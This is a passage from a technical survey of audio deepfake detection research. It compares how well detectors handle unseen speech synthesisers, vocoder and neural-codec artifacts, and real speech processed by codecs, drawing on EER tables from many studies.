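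An average over a whole collection can hide large differences between synthesisers. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, therefore tested eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 against each generator separately. They count 17 generators, although their results cover 15: six complete text-to-speech systems and nine vocoders. All the bona fide recordings came from the LibriSpeech collection of audiobooks. These are the EERs (%) for five of the text-to-speech systems:

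| Synthesiser | AASIST | XLSR-SLS | XLSR-Conformer | Best of all eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 26.7 | 2.6 |
| Grad-TTS | 37.7 | 44.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| YourTTS | 42.7 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| Matcha-TTS | 41.7 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 24.3 |
| MaskGCT | 56.9 | 24.9 | 41.9 | 24.9 |

The best EER on the sixth system, FireRedTTS-1S, was 30.9%. All eight detectors therefore had trouble with the three most recent designs. On each of the others, at least one detector did well, but not always the same one. XLSR-SLS was the best on FastSpeech2 and close to chance on Grad-TTS, while XLSR-Conformer did well on Grad-TTS and poorly on FastSpeech2. A user who doesn't know which synthesiser an attacker has chosen can't know which of these two detectors to trust.

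The audiobook recordings were also new to the detectors, but they were the same in every comparison, so they can't explain these differences. XLSR-SLS separated them from one older vocoder's output with an EER of 0.6%. The vocoder, which is the final component, doesn't explain the differences either, because XLSR-SLS's error ranged from 2.6% to 48.4% across FastSpeech2, Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS, which were all paired with a HiFi-GAN vocoder.

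The ASVspoof 5 results from Dowerah and colleagues are not good evidence about transfer from ASVspoof 2019, because some may come from detectors with different training. They report an EER of 29.12% for AASIST, identical to the official baseline's, and 18.76% for XLSR-SLS. Mao and colleagues report 1.73% on the same set for what appears to be the same XLSR-SLS detector.

Berisha and colleagues examined how detection errors varied with the release year of synthetic speech, using existing results for Wav2Vec-SCL, a detector that uses XLS-R features. The results covered more than 160 sets of synthetic speech, most from different generation systems, each paired with nine collections of bona fide speech. For each type of bona fide speech, such as audiobooks or meetings, they averaged the EERs of all synthetic sets released in the same year. Errors were low for sets from 2019 and 2021, modest for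 2022 and much higher for 2024. They were highest when the bona fide speech came from meetings, interviews or social media.

Berisha and colleagues conclude that newer synthesisers no longer leave the artifacts that detectors use. But their comparison does not separate release year from type of fake. Their pool includes LlamaPartialSpoof, a 2024 collection in which many recordings are genuine apart from a short synthetic passage. Selvarajan and colleagues' detector caught 99.97% of the fully synthetic recordings in that collection, but only 4% of the recordings that were less than one-tenth synthetic. Including partial fakes in the 2024 group could therefore raise its average error even if synthesisers had not improved. The trend agrees with Mao and colleagues' results, but its size is uncertain.

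### Is the synthesiser the cause?

A new collection usually brings new speakers, microphones and compression as well as new synthesisers. In a small experiment that preceded their main benchmark, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, changed the synthesiser and the speakers separately. They trained four detectors, including AASIST, to distinguish real speech from the output of one synthesiser, F5-TTS. They then tested them on F5-TTS and on a second synthesiser, HierSpeech++, with familiar and new speakers. The detectors' average EERs were as follows:

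| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++ | 39.6% | 54.8% |

Changing the synthesiser worsened detection far more than changing the speakers did. However, a detector trained on a single synthesiser is likely to learn that synthesiser's own marks, and none of the four detectors used self-supervised features. The experiment therefore shows how badly narrow training can fail, rather than how a typical modern detector would perform.

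The main TwinShift benchmark has six pairs, each combining a synthesiser with a source of bona fide speech. Each detector is trained on one pair and tested on all six. Three of the pairs, with the synthesisers MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs, draw their bona fide speech from the same two collections, though from different speakers. Detectors trained on one of these three pairs and tested on another of the three had an average EER of 4.4%, even though the synthesiser was new to them. On the three pairs with other bona fide collections, the same detectors had EERs of 22% to 84%.

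This pattern complicates the conclusion of the smaller experiment. The three synthesisers may share a mark, or the detectors may have learned a collection artifact, which here would be whatever distinguishes those two collections of real recordings from clean synthetic speech in general. The most extreme result also suggests something similar. Detectors trained on LibriTTS recordings and the synthesiser OZSpeech had EERs of 94% to 97% on the MeloTTS pair. They ranked the two classes almost perfectly but in reverse, so they must have relied on a strong difference that had little to do with synthesis in general.

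The clearest evidence separating the effect of a new generator from that of new real recordings comes from sound effects rather than speech. In *SynSFX*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,452 clips from seven models that generate sounds from text descriptions, and 16,922 real clips. They fine-tuned two detectors on some of these clips: AASIST, and EAT-AASIST, which adds a larger pretrained audio model. They then tested the detectors after replacing the real clips with urban recordings from another dataset, the generators with a commercial service, or both.

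| Real clips | Generator | AASIST's EER | EAT-AASIST's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | Familiar | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| New source | Familiar | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Familiar source | New | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| New source | New | 26.2% | 30.1% |

New real recordings made little difference to the EER, but the new generator raised it by more than 20 percentage points in both detectors. Li and colleagues had converted all clips to the same sampling rate and peak volume, which rules out some simple collection artifacts as the cause. Training on seven generators was evidently not enough for either detector to recognise clips from the eighth. But the test included only one unseen generator, with fewer than 600 clips, and another might have been easier to detect. The result also may not carry over to speech, which has a more regular structure than sound effects.

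A detector can do well on some unseen synthesisers and badly on others. Hong, Jiang and colleagues trained a detector with XLS-R features and AASIST's classifier on the three recent voice-cloning systems mentioned above, all speaking Mandarin. Its EER rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on eight newer text-to-speech systems, though that test had only 326 clips. On the two ASVspoof 2021 tracks, its EER was 3.48% and 4.59%. Hong and colleagues treat those tracks as a test of transfer from Mandarin to English, but the synthesisers in them were also new to the detector and several years older than the ones it was trained on. A detector trained on recent synthesisers may therefore do well on unfamiliar older ones.

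### Detectors with low error rates on new attacks

Detectors trained on a single dataset sometimes generalise better than the failures above suggest. Beheshti and colleagues trained a small classifier on four layers of XLS-R, using only ASVspoof 2019 and leaving XLS-R unchanged. They reported an EER of 4.94% on In-the-Wild and an average of 4.81% across five collections outside ASVspoof 2019. In Dowerah and colleagues' comparison, AASIST had an EER of 43.0% on In-the-Wild.

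However, they chose the four layers by testing every layer on six datasets, including In-the-Wild, so the test data influenced the design even though the classifier did not train on them. In an earlier study that Beheshti and colleagues cite, the best single layer, also picked using the test results, had an EER of 5.6% on In-the-Wild, while a detector that pooled all the layers had 9.8%. The pooled detector did not require choosing a layer on the test data, and it was still a large improvement over AASIST. Self-supervised features therefore help on unfamiliar fakes, although the results on SONAR show that the benefit can be much smaller for some of them.

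The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Speech DF Arena leaderboard. In September 2025, its three commercial detectors had equal error rates of 9.9% to 16.3% on ASVspoof 5, with Resemble's the highest. By July 2026, the commercial entries included Modulate's VELMA-2 at 0.38%, Resemble's Detect-3B Omni at 0.45% and Hiya's detector at 0.79%.

The published comparisons list these systems' sizes and error rates but not their training data, so it is impossible to tell whether the systems had met the sixteen evaluation attacks in training. The official training portion does not contain those attacks, but a developer who added other public collections might have included some of the same synthesisers. The evaluation recordings and their labels are also public. There is no evidence that any of these companies trained on them, but Dowerah and colleagues plan to release future test sets without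 labels to reduce the risk of leakage.

*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discloses much more about its detector, which reached 1.4% on ASVspoof 5 and the lowest pooled EER on the leaderboard at the time. The detector was trained on 14 collections of synthetic speech, whose labels list 150 generators in total, probably with some overlap. The training data include the eight official training attacks of ASVspoof 5 but not its evaluation set, though a public system such as YourTTS could still have been among the other generators. They also include the official training portions of several other leaderboard collections, among them DFADD and LibriSeVoc, so the detector's EER of 0% on those two is weak evidence about new synthesisers.

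Much of the improvement Lin and colleagues achieved came from how they sampled and altered the training recordings. Just merging the collections gave an EER of 19.7% on ASVspoof 5, close to the 18.8% of XLSR+SLS, which was trained only on the 2019 attacks. Sampling the attacks evenly and adding more real speech reduced the EER to 13.6%. They then altered about half the training recordings at random, adding noise, reverberation, filtering, lost packets or compression with one of nine codecs. This reduced the EER to 1.4% with no added synthesisers.

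Most of the 13.6% error therefore can't have been an unavoidable result of new attacks. Several of the nine codecs, including Opus, MP3 and the neural codec EnCodec, also appear in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation. The detector had probably learned differences between real and synthetic speech that also held for the new attacks, but could not use them reliably after unfamiliar compression. Errors on a new benchmark can seem to come from new synthesisers when the main cause is how the recordings were transmitted.

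The same recipe also cut AASIST's EER from 43.0% to 2.2% on In-the-Wild and from 35.5% to 15.9% on ASVspoof 5, so its earlier failures were not due to its architecture alone. But its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 16.2%, from 0.8% when it was trained on that benchmark alone. Broad training may have weakened shortcuts that worked only on ASVspoof 2019, or the network may have been too small to learn so many conditions well. The larger self-supervised model in Lin and colleagues' main detector avoided this loss and scored 0.2%.

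### Performance on recent synthesisers

The attacks in ASVspoof 5 are no longer especially new, so a low EER on them doesn't guarantee success against current voice cloning. Selvarajan and colleagues tested their company's detector, ARCAS 290M, on EchoFake, which contains eleven cloning systems released between 2023 and 2025. It caught 99.84% of the fakes in their original form and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the corresponding real recordings. In another collection, it caught every sample from 16 of 17 synthesisers that combine a language model with a neural codec.

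Both collections include MaskGCT, on which all eight of Mao and colleagues' detectors had an EER of at least 24.9%. The ARCAS results therefore show that a detector can identify speech from recent synthesisers. But the company does not state what ARCAS was trained on, and these synthesisers were available before its tests in 2026, so the results do not show that a detector can do this before training on them.

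Hiding the test labels stops developers from training on the answers, but not from training on the synthesisers used in the test. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a leaderboard with hidden labels, run by the company Podonos. ARCAS came first of 28 systems, with 99.93% accuracy. The test set is also built from three widely used public speech collections, so developers may already know the real voices and recording conditions.

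ARCAS did worse on a collection of social-media recordings in 14 languages, where it caught 78.8% of the fakes and flagged 4.3% of the real recordings, with an EER of 11.05%. Most of the fakes came from unknown, probably commercial, synthesisers, so this was closer to a test on an unseen synthesiser, but platform compression, music and editing also made it harder. Selvarajan and colleagues also cite an evaluation of audio circulated in 2024, in which the best of eight commercial detectors had an accuracy of 89% and an AUROC of 0.93. Both results are much better than chance but much worse than the error rates below 1% on the leaderboard.

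### The coverage debt argument

Berisha and colleagues argue that collecting more data cannot keep detectors up to date with new conditions, because devices, rooms, codecs, speaking styles, languages and synthesisers can occur in any combination. If a detector needs *n* recordings of each combination, the total is *n* times the product of the number of options for each factor. They call the gap between the combinations that need coverage and those in the training data the "coverage debt".

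If a detector needs 100 recordings of every combination of 10 devices, 10 codecs, 10 languages and 50 synthesisers, it needs 5 million recordings. Adding one synthesiser requires another 100,000 to cover it with every device, codec and language, while adding one codec to the original set requires 500,000 because it can occur with any of the 50 synthesisers. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the detector handles badly, so a low average error offers limited protection.

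The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a detector must see nearly every combination. Berisha and colleagues defend this by arguing that the differences between real and synthetic speech are too inconsistent to carry over from one condition to another. Lin and colleagues provide evidence against a strong version of this claim. They applied codecs and noise to existing recordings at random and did not need examples of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation attacks under each of the twelve conditions. Software can also simulate a known codec easily, so developers don't have to collect new recordings for every combination that includes it.

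This solution is less useful for synthesisers, because a developer cannot simulate one whose design is unknown. Berisha and colleagues had already trained their detector with noise, reverberation and codec distortion, but its errors increased on the 2024 collections. Li and colleagues' test with familiar real clips and a new generator supports the same conclusion. The coverage debt argument therefore seems strongest for new synthesis methods, although training on many older methods may make some new ones easier to detect.

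ARCAS's detection rate on EchoFake's synthetic recordings fell from 99.84% to 57.6% when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. An attacker therefore does not need a new synthesiser to get fakes past the detector. ARCAS made most of its mistakes with high confidence, so Selvarajan and colleagues conclude that lowering the threshold would raise false alarms faster than it would recover missed fakes.

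Berisha and colleagues also claim that, regardless of coverage, some real and synthetic recordings will become indistinguishable as synthetic speech improves and transmission removes detail. They say this guarantees a minimum error rate for any detector. Such a minimum is likely for short or badly degraded recordings, but we can't tell how large it is from the high error rates of particular detectors, because a better detector may find differences they missed. On ASVspoof 5, ARCAS made 521 errors in 680,774 recordings, so any minimum for that test set must be below 0.1%.

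## Do speech synthesisers share a detectable step, and what does relying on it cost?

Most current synthesisers finish with a decoder that turns a compact description of speech into a waveform, and a detector can learn the marks this step leaves. Detectors trained only on real speech and copies of it made with vocoders or codecs can detect the output of complete synthesisers, including some not represented in the training data. But decoders leave different marks, so speech from a synthesiser with an unfamiliar decoder may still go undetected. People also use the same kinds of decoder to compress and clean up genuine recordings, and a detector that relies on decoder marks tends to flag those recordings too.

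### Why the last stage leaves marks

A synthesiser turns text into one of two intermediate descriptions. Some designs predict acoustic features, usually a mel spectrogram. Many newer ones predict codec tokens, which are index numbers of entries in a learned codebook, often at about 50 time steps per second. The description omits most of the fine detail, so the vocoder or codec decoder must fill it in to produce 16,000 or more audio samples per second.

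The upsampling itself can leave steady tones, as the OpenVoice example showed. Liu and Liu trace a related effect in decoders that end with an inverse short-time Fourier transform, which builds the waveform by adding short overlapping frames. CosyVoice 2 outputs 24,000 samples per second and starts a new frame every 4 samples, so anything that stays constant from frame to frame repeats 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 times per second. This can produce a tone at 6,000 Hz. An earlier layer has a peak at 2,000 Hz, which can reappear at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both frequencies in 200 CosyVoice 2 recordings. A detector that takes audio at 16,000 samples per second can use only the peak near 6,000 Hz, because that audio contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

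*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) attributes the pattern of peaks in generated music to the network's architecture alone, regardless of its training data or learned weights. Architecture alone does determine where peaks can occur, but not how strong they are.

The marks also differ between vocoders. Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, found distinct fingerprints for eight of them. So although nearly all synthesisers have a last stage, the marks it leaves are component-level signatures.

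How well such marks transfer depends on the synthesiser. Liu and Liu trained a small classifier on measurements of these peaks and general descriptions of the spectrum, leaving out one of seven synthesisers at a time. The EER on the omitted synthesiser ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.7% for MeloTTS, with the same human recordings in every test.

### Training on vocoded copies of real speech

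If the vocoder leaves the marks, a developer can collect examples of them without running a whole synthesiser. Wang and Yamagishi did this by copy-synthesis in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created* (2023). They computed the mel spectrogram of a real recording and fed it to a vocoder, which produced a new waveform with the same words, speaker and timing. They labelled the original real and the copy fake, and trained a detector on both. This requires no transcript or model of the speaker's voice. By contrast, the attacks in ASVspoof 2019 took more than ten organisations six months to produce.

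*AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) describes a similar collection, LibriSeVoc, in which six vocoders each copied the same 13,201 recordings. Every vocoder received the same spectrograms, so any differences between the copies must come from the vocoders.

It is hard to make the vocoder the only difference between real and fake recordings. Wang and Yamagishi first used vocoders that ran at 24,000 samples per second, so they had to convert their 16,000-sample recordings up to that rate and back down. The resulting detector had an EER of 41.1% on In-the-Wild, the collection of fakes of public figures. Using different vocoders that ran at the original rate lowered the EER to 36.5%, and training those vocoders further on the recordings they would copy lowered it to 19.5%. The earlier detectors had probably learned marks left by resampling, or by vocoders that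 reproduced unfamiliar recordings poorly.

The final recipe randomly distorted the training recordings and added a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class recordings together and pushes the two classes apart. Each training batch contained a real recording and its four vocoded copies. The table compares this recipe with two others that used the same detector design, distortion and loss. One used the actual attacks from ASVspoof 2019, and the other used vocoded copies without keeping them in the same batch as their originals. The figures are EERs (%).

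| Test set | Actual attacks | Vocoded copies, unpaired | Vocoded copies, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| ASVspoof 2019, silence trimmed | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone track | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| The same track, silence trimmed | 27.0 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| The same track, silence trimmed | 16.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
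| WaveFake | 24.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| In-the-Wild | 17.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| All pooled | 13.7 | 13.2 | 11.3 |

Training on the actual attacks gave better results than training on vocoded copies on all three original ASVspoof sets, but worse results on all three trimmed versions. This fits the silence shortcut described earlier. A vocoded copy has the same pauses as its original, so a detector trained on copies can't learn to use pause length to tell them apart.

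The improvement on In-the-Wild is the best evidence here that vocoder marks carry over to complete synthesisers. WaveFake is an easier test because its fakes are vocoded copies, some made with types of vocoder used in training. The pooled EER, calculated with one threshold for all the test sets, improved by only 2.4 percentage points.

The range of vocoders used in training also mattered. Wang and Yamagishi left out autoregressive vocoders, which generate audio one sample at a time, because some run more than 100 times slower than real time. Their detector did worse on attacks that used such vocoders, but it still worked on older signal-processing vocoders that were also missing from training.

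Training on vocoded copies failed with detectors that lacked self-supervised features. When Wang and Yamagishi trained AASIST this way, its equal error rate (EER) was 39.8% on ASVspoof 2019 and 58.7% on In-the-Wild, compared with 1.5% and 46.9% when they trained it on actual attacks. The copies isolate the traces a vocoder leaves, but a small network may still learn details specific to the four vocoders used.

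A detector designed to find vocoder marks had a similar problem when Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, tested it on FOICE, a system that generates a person's voice from a photograph of their face. The detector caught 82 of 687 fakes and wrongly flagged 745 of 2,958 real recordings, and its EER was 56.6%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that FOICE's output lacks many of the usual vocoder artifacts. But FOICE also ends in a vocoder, so it may leave marks that the detector had not learned.

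Training the detector further on FOICE lowered its equal error rate (EER) on FOICE to 0.4%, but its accuracy on SpeechT5, a synthesiser absent from both rounds of training, fell from 38.7% to 3.9%. This loss was not inevitable, since a detector designed to separate general features from source-specific ones improved on SpeechT5 after the same further training.

### Copies made with neural codecs

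A neural codec's encoder compresses the audio, its quantiser converts the result into tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into sound. A synthesiser can use a language model to predict the tokens and then pass them to the codec's decoder. The counterpart of a vocoded copy is therefore a real recording that has gone through the whole codec.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CodecFake+*, made such copies of about 43,000 recordings with each of 31 codec models. They tested detectors on speech from 17 codec-based generators, taking samples from the demonstration pages of 16 and running the other, MaskGCT, themselves. A detector with self-supervised features, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 18.9% on this speech. When they trained the same design on copies from one codec at a time, only six of the 31 codecs gave a lower EER, and the lowest was just under 14%.

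Pooling the copies from all 31 codecs raised the EER to 50%, which is chance. Chen, Du and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They got an EER of 11.9% by balancing the copies between decoders that upsample with transposed convolution and decoders that use an inverse Fourier transform. Using four times as many copies and adding the ASVspoof 5 training data lowered it to 8.1%.

These figures are uncertain because the test set is small. MaskGCT supplied 576 of the 931 fakes, while seven other generators supplied fewer than ten each. The confidence interval for the 8.1% result runs from 3.3% to 23.2%, and the one for the ASVspoof 2019 detector from 13.9% to 38.6%.

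MaskGCT suggests which part of a codec matters. Its codec has an encoder derived from the DAC codec and a decoder like that of Vocos, which uses an inverse Fourier transform. The Vocos codec takes its encoder and quantiser from EnCodec, so the two differ mainly in their decoders. Chen, Du and colleagues trained detectors on copies of recordings from the VCTK speech collection, then tested the detectors on two sets of MaskGCT speech, one based on VCTK and one on other recordings.

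| Training fakes | Shared with MaskGCT | EER, VCTK | EER, other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec copies (lower bit rate) | Neither part closely | 12.9% | 27.1% |
| Vocos copies (lower bit rate) | Decoder type | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| DAC copies | Encoder design | 22.5% | 56.9% |
| FACodec copies | Neither part | 22.8% | 3.8% |
| MaskGCT's own speech | Everything | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Replacing EnCodec's decoder with that of Vocos greatly reduced the error on both sets, while sharing an encoder design with DAC did not help. Both results would be expected if the marks come mainly from the decoder. FACodec fits this explanation less well, because it gave the lowest error on the second set despite having a different kind of decoder. It separates content, speaker and prosody during compression, and Chen, Du and colleagues suggest that training a detector on its copies helps it detect flaws in these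 attributes.

A detector trained on MaskGCT's own speech had perfect results on VCTK but an equal error rate of 12.3% on new recordings, so it had probably learned something specific to how MaskGCT reproduces VCTK. Some other training data worked better for detecting MaskGCT on the new recordings.

### What does "unseen" mean when synthesisers share parts?

Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, provide the clearest test of how much a part shared between synthesisers can help a detector recognise speech from a new one. They trained two detectors with XLS-R features on speech from four generators, then tested them on those four and two others. One detector used AASIST's classifier, and the other used LWBN, which focuses on modelling real speech.

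| Generator | Codec or tokenizer | In training | EER, AASIST's classifier | EER, LWBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS5 | EnCodec | Yes | 2.75% | 1.50% |
| CSM | Mimi | Yes | 7.50% | 4.25% |
| OpenAudio S1-mini | DAC | Yes | 5.50% | 3.42% |
| CosyVoice 2 | S3Tokenizer | Yes | 7.83% | 5.50% |
| Chatterbox | S3Tokenizer | No | 9.25% | 7.33% |
| Llasa | XCodec2 | No | 23.75% | 24.08% |

Chatterbox was barely harder to detect than CosyVoice 2, which uses the same tokenizer, while the equal error rate (EER) for Llasa was more than twice as high. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to characteristics that Chatterbox and CosyVoice 2 share.

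Neither generator contributed recordings to training, so both are unseen in the usual sense. Yet the detector would appear to generalise well if a benchmark held out only Chatterbox, and poorly if it held out only Llasa. The average error rate over the two (16.5% for the first detector) would not represent its performance on either. A low error rate on "unseen models" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts those models share with the ones in training.

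The comparison has only one generator of each kind, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap. Llasa has 8 billion parameters to Chatterbox's 0.5 billion, and Xiao and colleagues describe its prosody as highly convincing. The shared tokenizer, S3Tokenizer, can't leave marks in the sound by itself, because it only produces tokens, which a separate model turns into audio. The shared marks may come from similar decoders, or from similar ways of filling in what the tokens leave out.

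Codec marks also seem to help little in detecting older kinds of synthesis. The same two detectors had EERs of 51.6% and 68.0% on ASVspoof 5. Versions trained instead on ASVspoof 5 had EERs of 33.1% and 31.2% on the six codec-based generators.

### Real speech with the same marks

Neural codecs were originally designed to compress audio for storage and transmission, so genuine speech can pass through them too. Xiao and colleagues sent real test recordings through four of the codecs and compared them with the same fakes as before. The detector with AASIST's classifier had an EER of 10.7% against all six generators when the real speech was untouched. The EER rose to 17.8% with DAC, 24.5% with EnCodec and 31.0% with Mimi, but only to 10.9% with XCodec2. Because the fakes had not changed, the increases must come from the real recordings looking more like fakes.

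The three harmful codecs were those used by generators in the training data. XCodec2, which none of those generators used, did almost no harm. The pattern was reversed for fakes, where the generator with the unfamiliar codec was the hardest to detect. Both patterns make sense if the detector had learned to treat traces of particular codecs as evidence of a fake.

Xiao and colleagues then replaced about half the real training recordings with copies passed through one codec, labelling the copies real in one version and fake in another. The table gives the EERs for the detector with AASIST's classifier. The first three columns of figures are for distinguishing real speech passed through the codec from all the fakes, and the last three are for distinguishing untouched real speech from the output of the generator that uses the codec.

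| Codec (generator) | Coded real speech: no copies | Copies labelled real | Copies labelled fake | Generator: no copies | Copies labelled real | Copies labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (MARS5) | 24.5% | 6.6% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Mimi (CSM) | 31.0% | 13.2% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 6.2% |
| DAC (OpenAudio S1-mini) | 17.8% | 8.5% | 28.2% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| XCodec2 (Llasa) | 10.9% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

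Labelling the copies fake worsened detection of coded real speech for all four codecs, and it did not always improve detection of the matching generator. With DAC, it nearly doubled the error on that generator. Xiao and colleagues point out that DAC aims for high fidelity, so its copies are close to the originals, and labelling them fake led the detector to classify many untouched recordings as fake too.

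Labelling the copies real did little harm to detection for EnCodec and DAC, but for Mimi it nearly doubled the error on CSM. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend treating copies as real when the codec's main purpose is compression and as fake when it is synthesis. They leave open how to label copies from codecs that are good at both. A codec's purpose can also change, since a telephone service could adopt one designed for synthesis.

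Much of the detector's original failure on Llasa may have come from relying on familiar codecs rather than from never having been trained on XCodec2. Training it on XCodec2 copies labelled fake reduced its EER on Llasa by only 3.3 percentage points. Training it on Mimi copies labelled real reduced the EER by 10.6 points, to 13.2%, even though Llasa does not use Mimi. EnCodec and DAC copies labelled real also helped, as did all three with LWBN. Once codec marks appeared in both classes, the detector had to use other evidence, some of which also applied to Llasa.

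### How large is the damage?

The October 2026 study *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* measures the problem on a larger scale. Its ANC-Spoof dataset contains three existing speech collections and about 1.1 million compressed versions of their recordings, made with seven neural codecs. The paper tests seven published detectors, three of which were trained with codec-compressed copies labelled as fake.

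One of those three, XLS-R-2B, had the largest drop in performance, on a collection called FoR. Its EER rose from 1.01% on the original recordings to an average of 51.2% across the seven codecs. Conventional compression with MP3, AAC or Opus had almost no effect at 96 kilobits per second (1.06%), but raised the EER to 35.7% at 12 kilobits per second.

The paper concludes that training on codec copies makes detectors more fragile. The ASVspoof 2019 results clearly support this. Under neural compression, the three detectors trained this way had average error rates of 18% to 30%, compared with 6% to 9% for the other four. On In-the-Wild, the two groups had similar error rates after compression, roughly 24% to 38%. Error rates rose more for the detectors trained on codec copies mainly because they were much lower before compression.

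ANC-Spoof compresses both real and fake speech, so its EERs don't show whether the problem is false alarms or missed fakes. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by compressing only one class at a time. For AASIST, low-rate DAC and EnCodec made real speech look fake but left compressed fakes easy to tell from untouched real speech. X-Codec mainly made fakes harder to detect. Relying on codec marks can therefore explain the false alarms but not every failure under compression.

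The amount of compression matters too. With DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second, an extremely low rate, AASIST's EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 63.5%. In ANC-Spoof, which seems to use DAC at a much higher rate, AASIST's EER on the same collection was 1.6%.

Other legitimate processes besides compression can resemble synthesis. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) studied speech restoration, which cleans up a recording, and voice quality conversion, which can make a voice breathier or creakier. Both keep the speaker and the words. They trained a detector on speech with converted voice quality, keeping each recording's original real or fake label, but it accepted only about 12% of restored real recordings as real. Adding restored speech to the training raised this to 88%, which suggests that a detector may need training examples of each new kind of processing.

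They also trained a version with four labels, which recorded separately whether speech was real or synthetic and whether it had been processed. On ASVspoof 5, it distinguished processed from unprocessed speech (EER 0.01%) much more reliably than real from synthetic speech (EER 13.1%). In one run, it classified 683 of 2,000 processed real recordings as processed fakes, and none as unprocessed.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues propose that detectors report the two separately. This would avoid calling a recording fake just because it had been restored, but a user who needs to know whether a person spoke the words would still face the higher error rate. Recognising the processing also became much harder when it affected only part of a recording, with an EER of about 47% when a tenth of the speech was converted.

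### Training a detector to ignore codecs

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* offers a remedy called PCL-NET. During training, a codec compresses each recording, whether real or fake, and the copy keeps the original's label. XLS-R turns both versions into features, and training minimises the classification error on both versions plus 0.7 times the distance between their features. The distance term discourages the network from using marks left by the codec.

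The average EER under neural compression was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for the seven published detectors. But that comparison includes several weak detectors. The paper's own baseline, which has the same design but trained only on uncompressed speech, is a fairer one:

| Test | Baseline EER | PCL-NET EER, all seven codecs |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, neural compression | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild, neural compression | 23.5% | 23.4% |
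| FoR, neural compression | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 8.3% | 18.0% |
| FoR, uncompressed | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| CodecFake+ generators | 21.8% | 31.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues' generators | 29.4% | 23.1% |

The baseline's average under neural compression was about 24%, and nearly all of the improvement came from FoR. On In-the-Wild, PCL-NET did no better than the baseline on compressed speech and more than twice as badly on uncompressed speech. It was also worse than the baseline at detecting the CodecFake+ generators, though better at detecting those of Xiao and colleagues. The baseline never trained on compressed speech, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the consistency term from that of the extra recordings.

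XLS-R-2B did far better than PCL-NET on the two sets of codec-based generators, with EERs of 3.7% and 3.6%, but worse on compressed FoR recordings, where its average EER was at chance. Ignoring codec marks means losing useful evidence against codec-based fakes, but a detector that relies on them may be unusable where genuine callers' speech passes through a neural codec.

Kim and colleagues changed the codec instead of the detector. They added small modules to DAC and trained them to preserve sound quality and keep AASIST's decisions correct on both real and fake speech. At 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. The EER of RawNet2, which was not used to train the modules, fell from 25.7% to 13.2%. Sound quality was about the same as with modules trained for quality alone. The remedy would help only if codec developers adopted it, and 13.7% is still far above AASIST's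 usual error on this benchmark.

### Final components in image generators

The same approach has produced more consistent results in images. Liu and colleagues, who classify image generators by their last component, passed real photographs through that component in three generators: the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the part of JanusPro that turns tokens into pixels, and the denoiser that PixelFlow uses to increase resolution. They selected 100 varied outputs from each, added 300 real photographs, and fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, to tell the outputs from the real photographs.

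The resulting detector averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 test sets from generators it had not trained on. The test sets included images from the commercial systems Firefly and Midjourney, whose designs are not public, and images collected from social media. As in speech, some of the generators were not entirely new to the detector. Four test sets came from a satellite-image model derived from Stable Diffusion 2, a close relative of one of the training sources.

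However, shared components can't easily explain all of the success. A detector trained only on copies from the Stable Diffusion decoder was 99.7% accurate on DALL·E 3 and Emu3, which Liu and colleagues place in the other two categories. The three components may share some broader mark, even though their outputs formed visibly separate groups in DINOv3's features. A difference in how the real and copied images were prepared could also contribute. A simple file-format artifact is less likely, because accuracy was also high on social-media images, which came from other sources.

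None of the test sets was designed to include real photographs that someone had enlarged, restored or compressed with one of these components, though the equivalent case caused the most trouble in speech. The detector learned to call such images fake, because all 300 of its fake training examples were real photographs that had passed through a generator's final component.

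## Does machine-written text carry a mark common to all language models?

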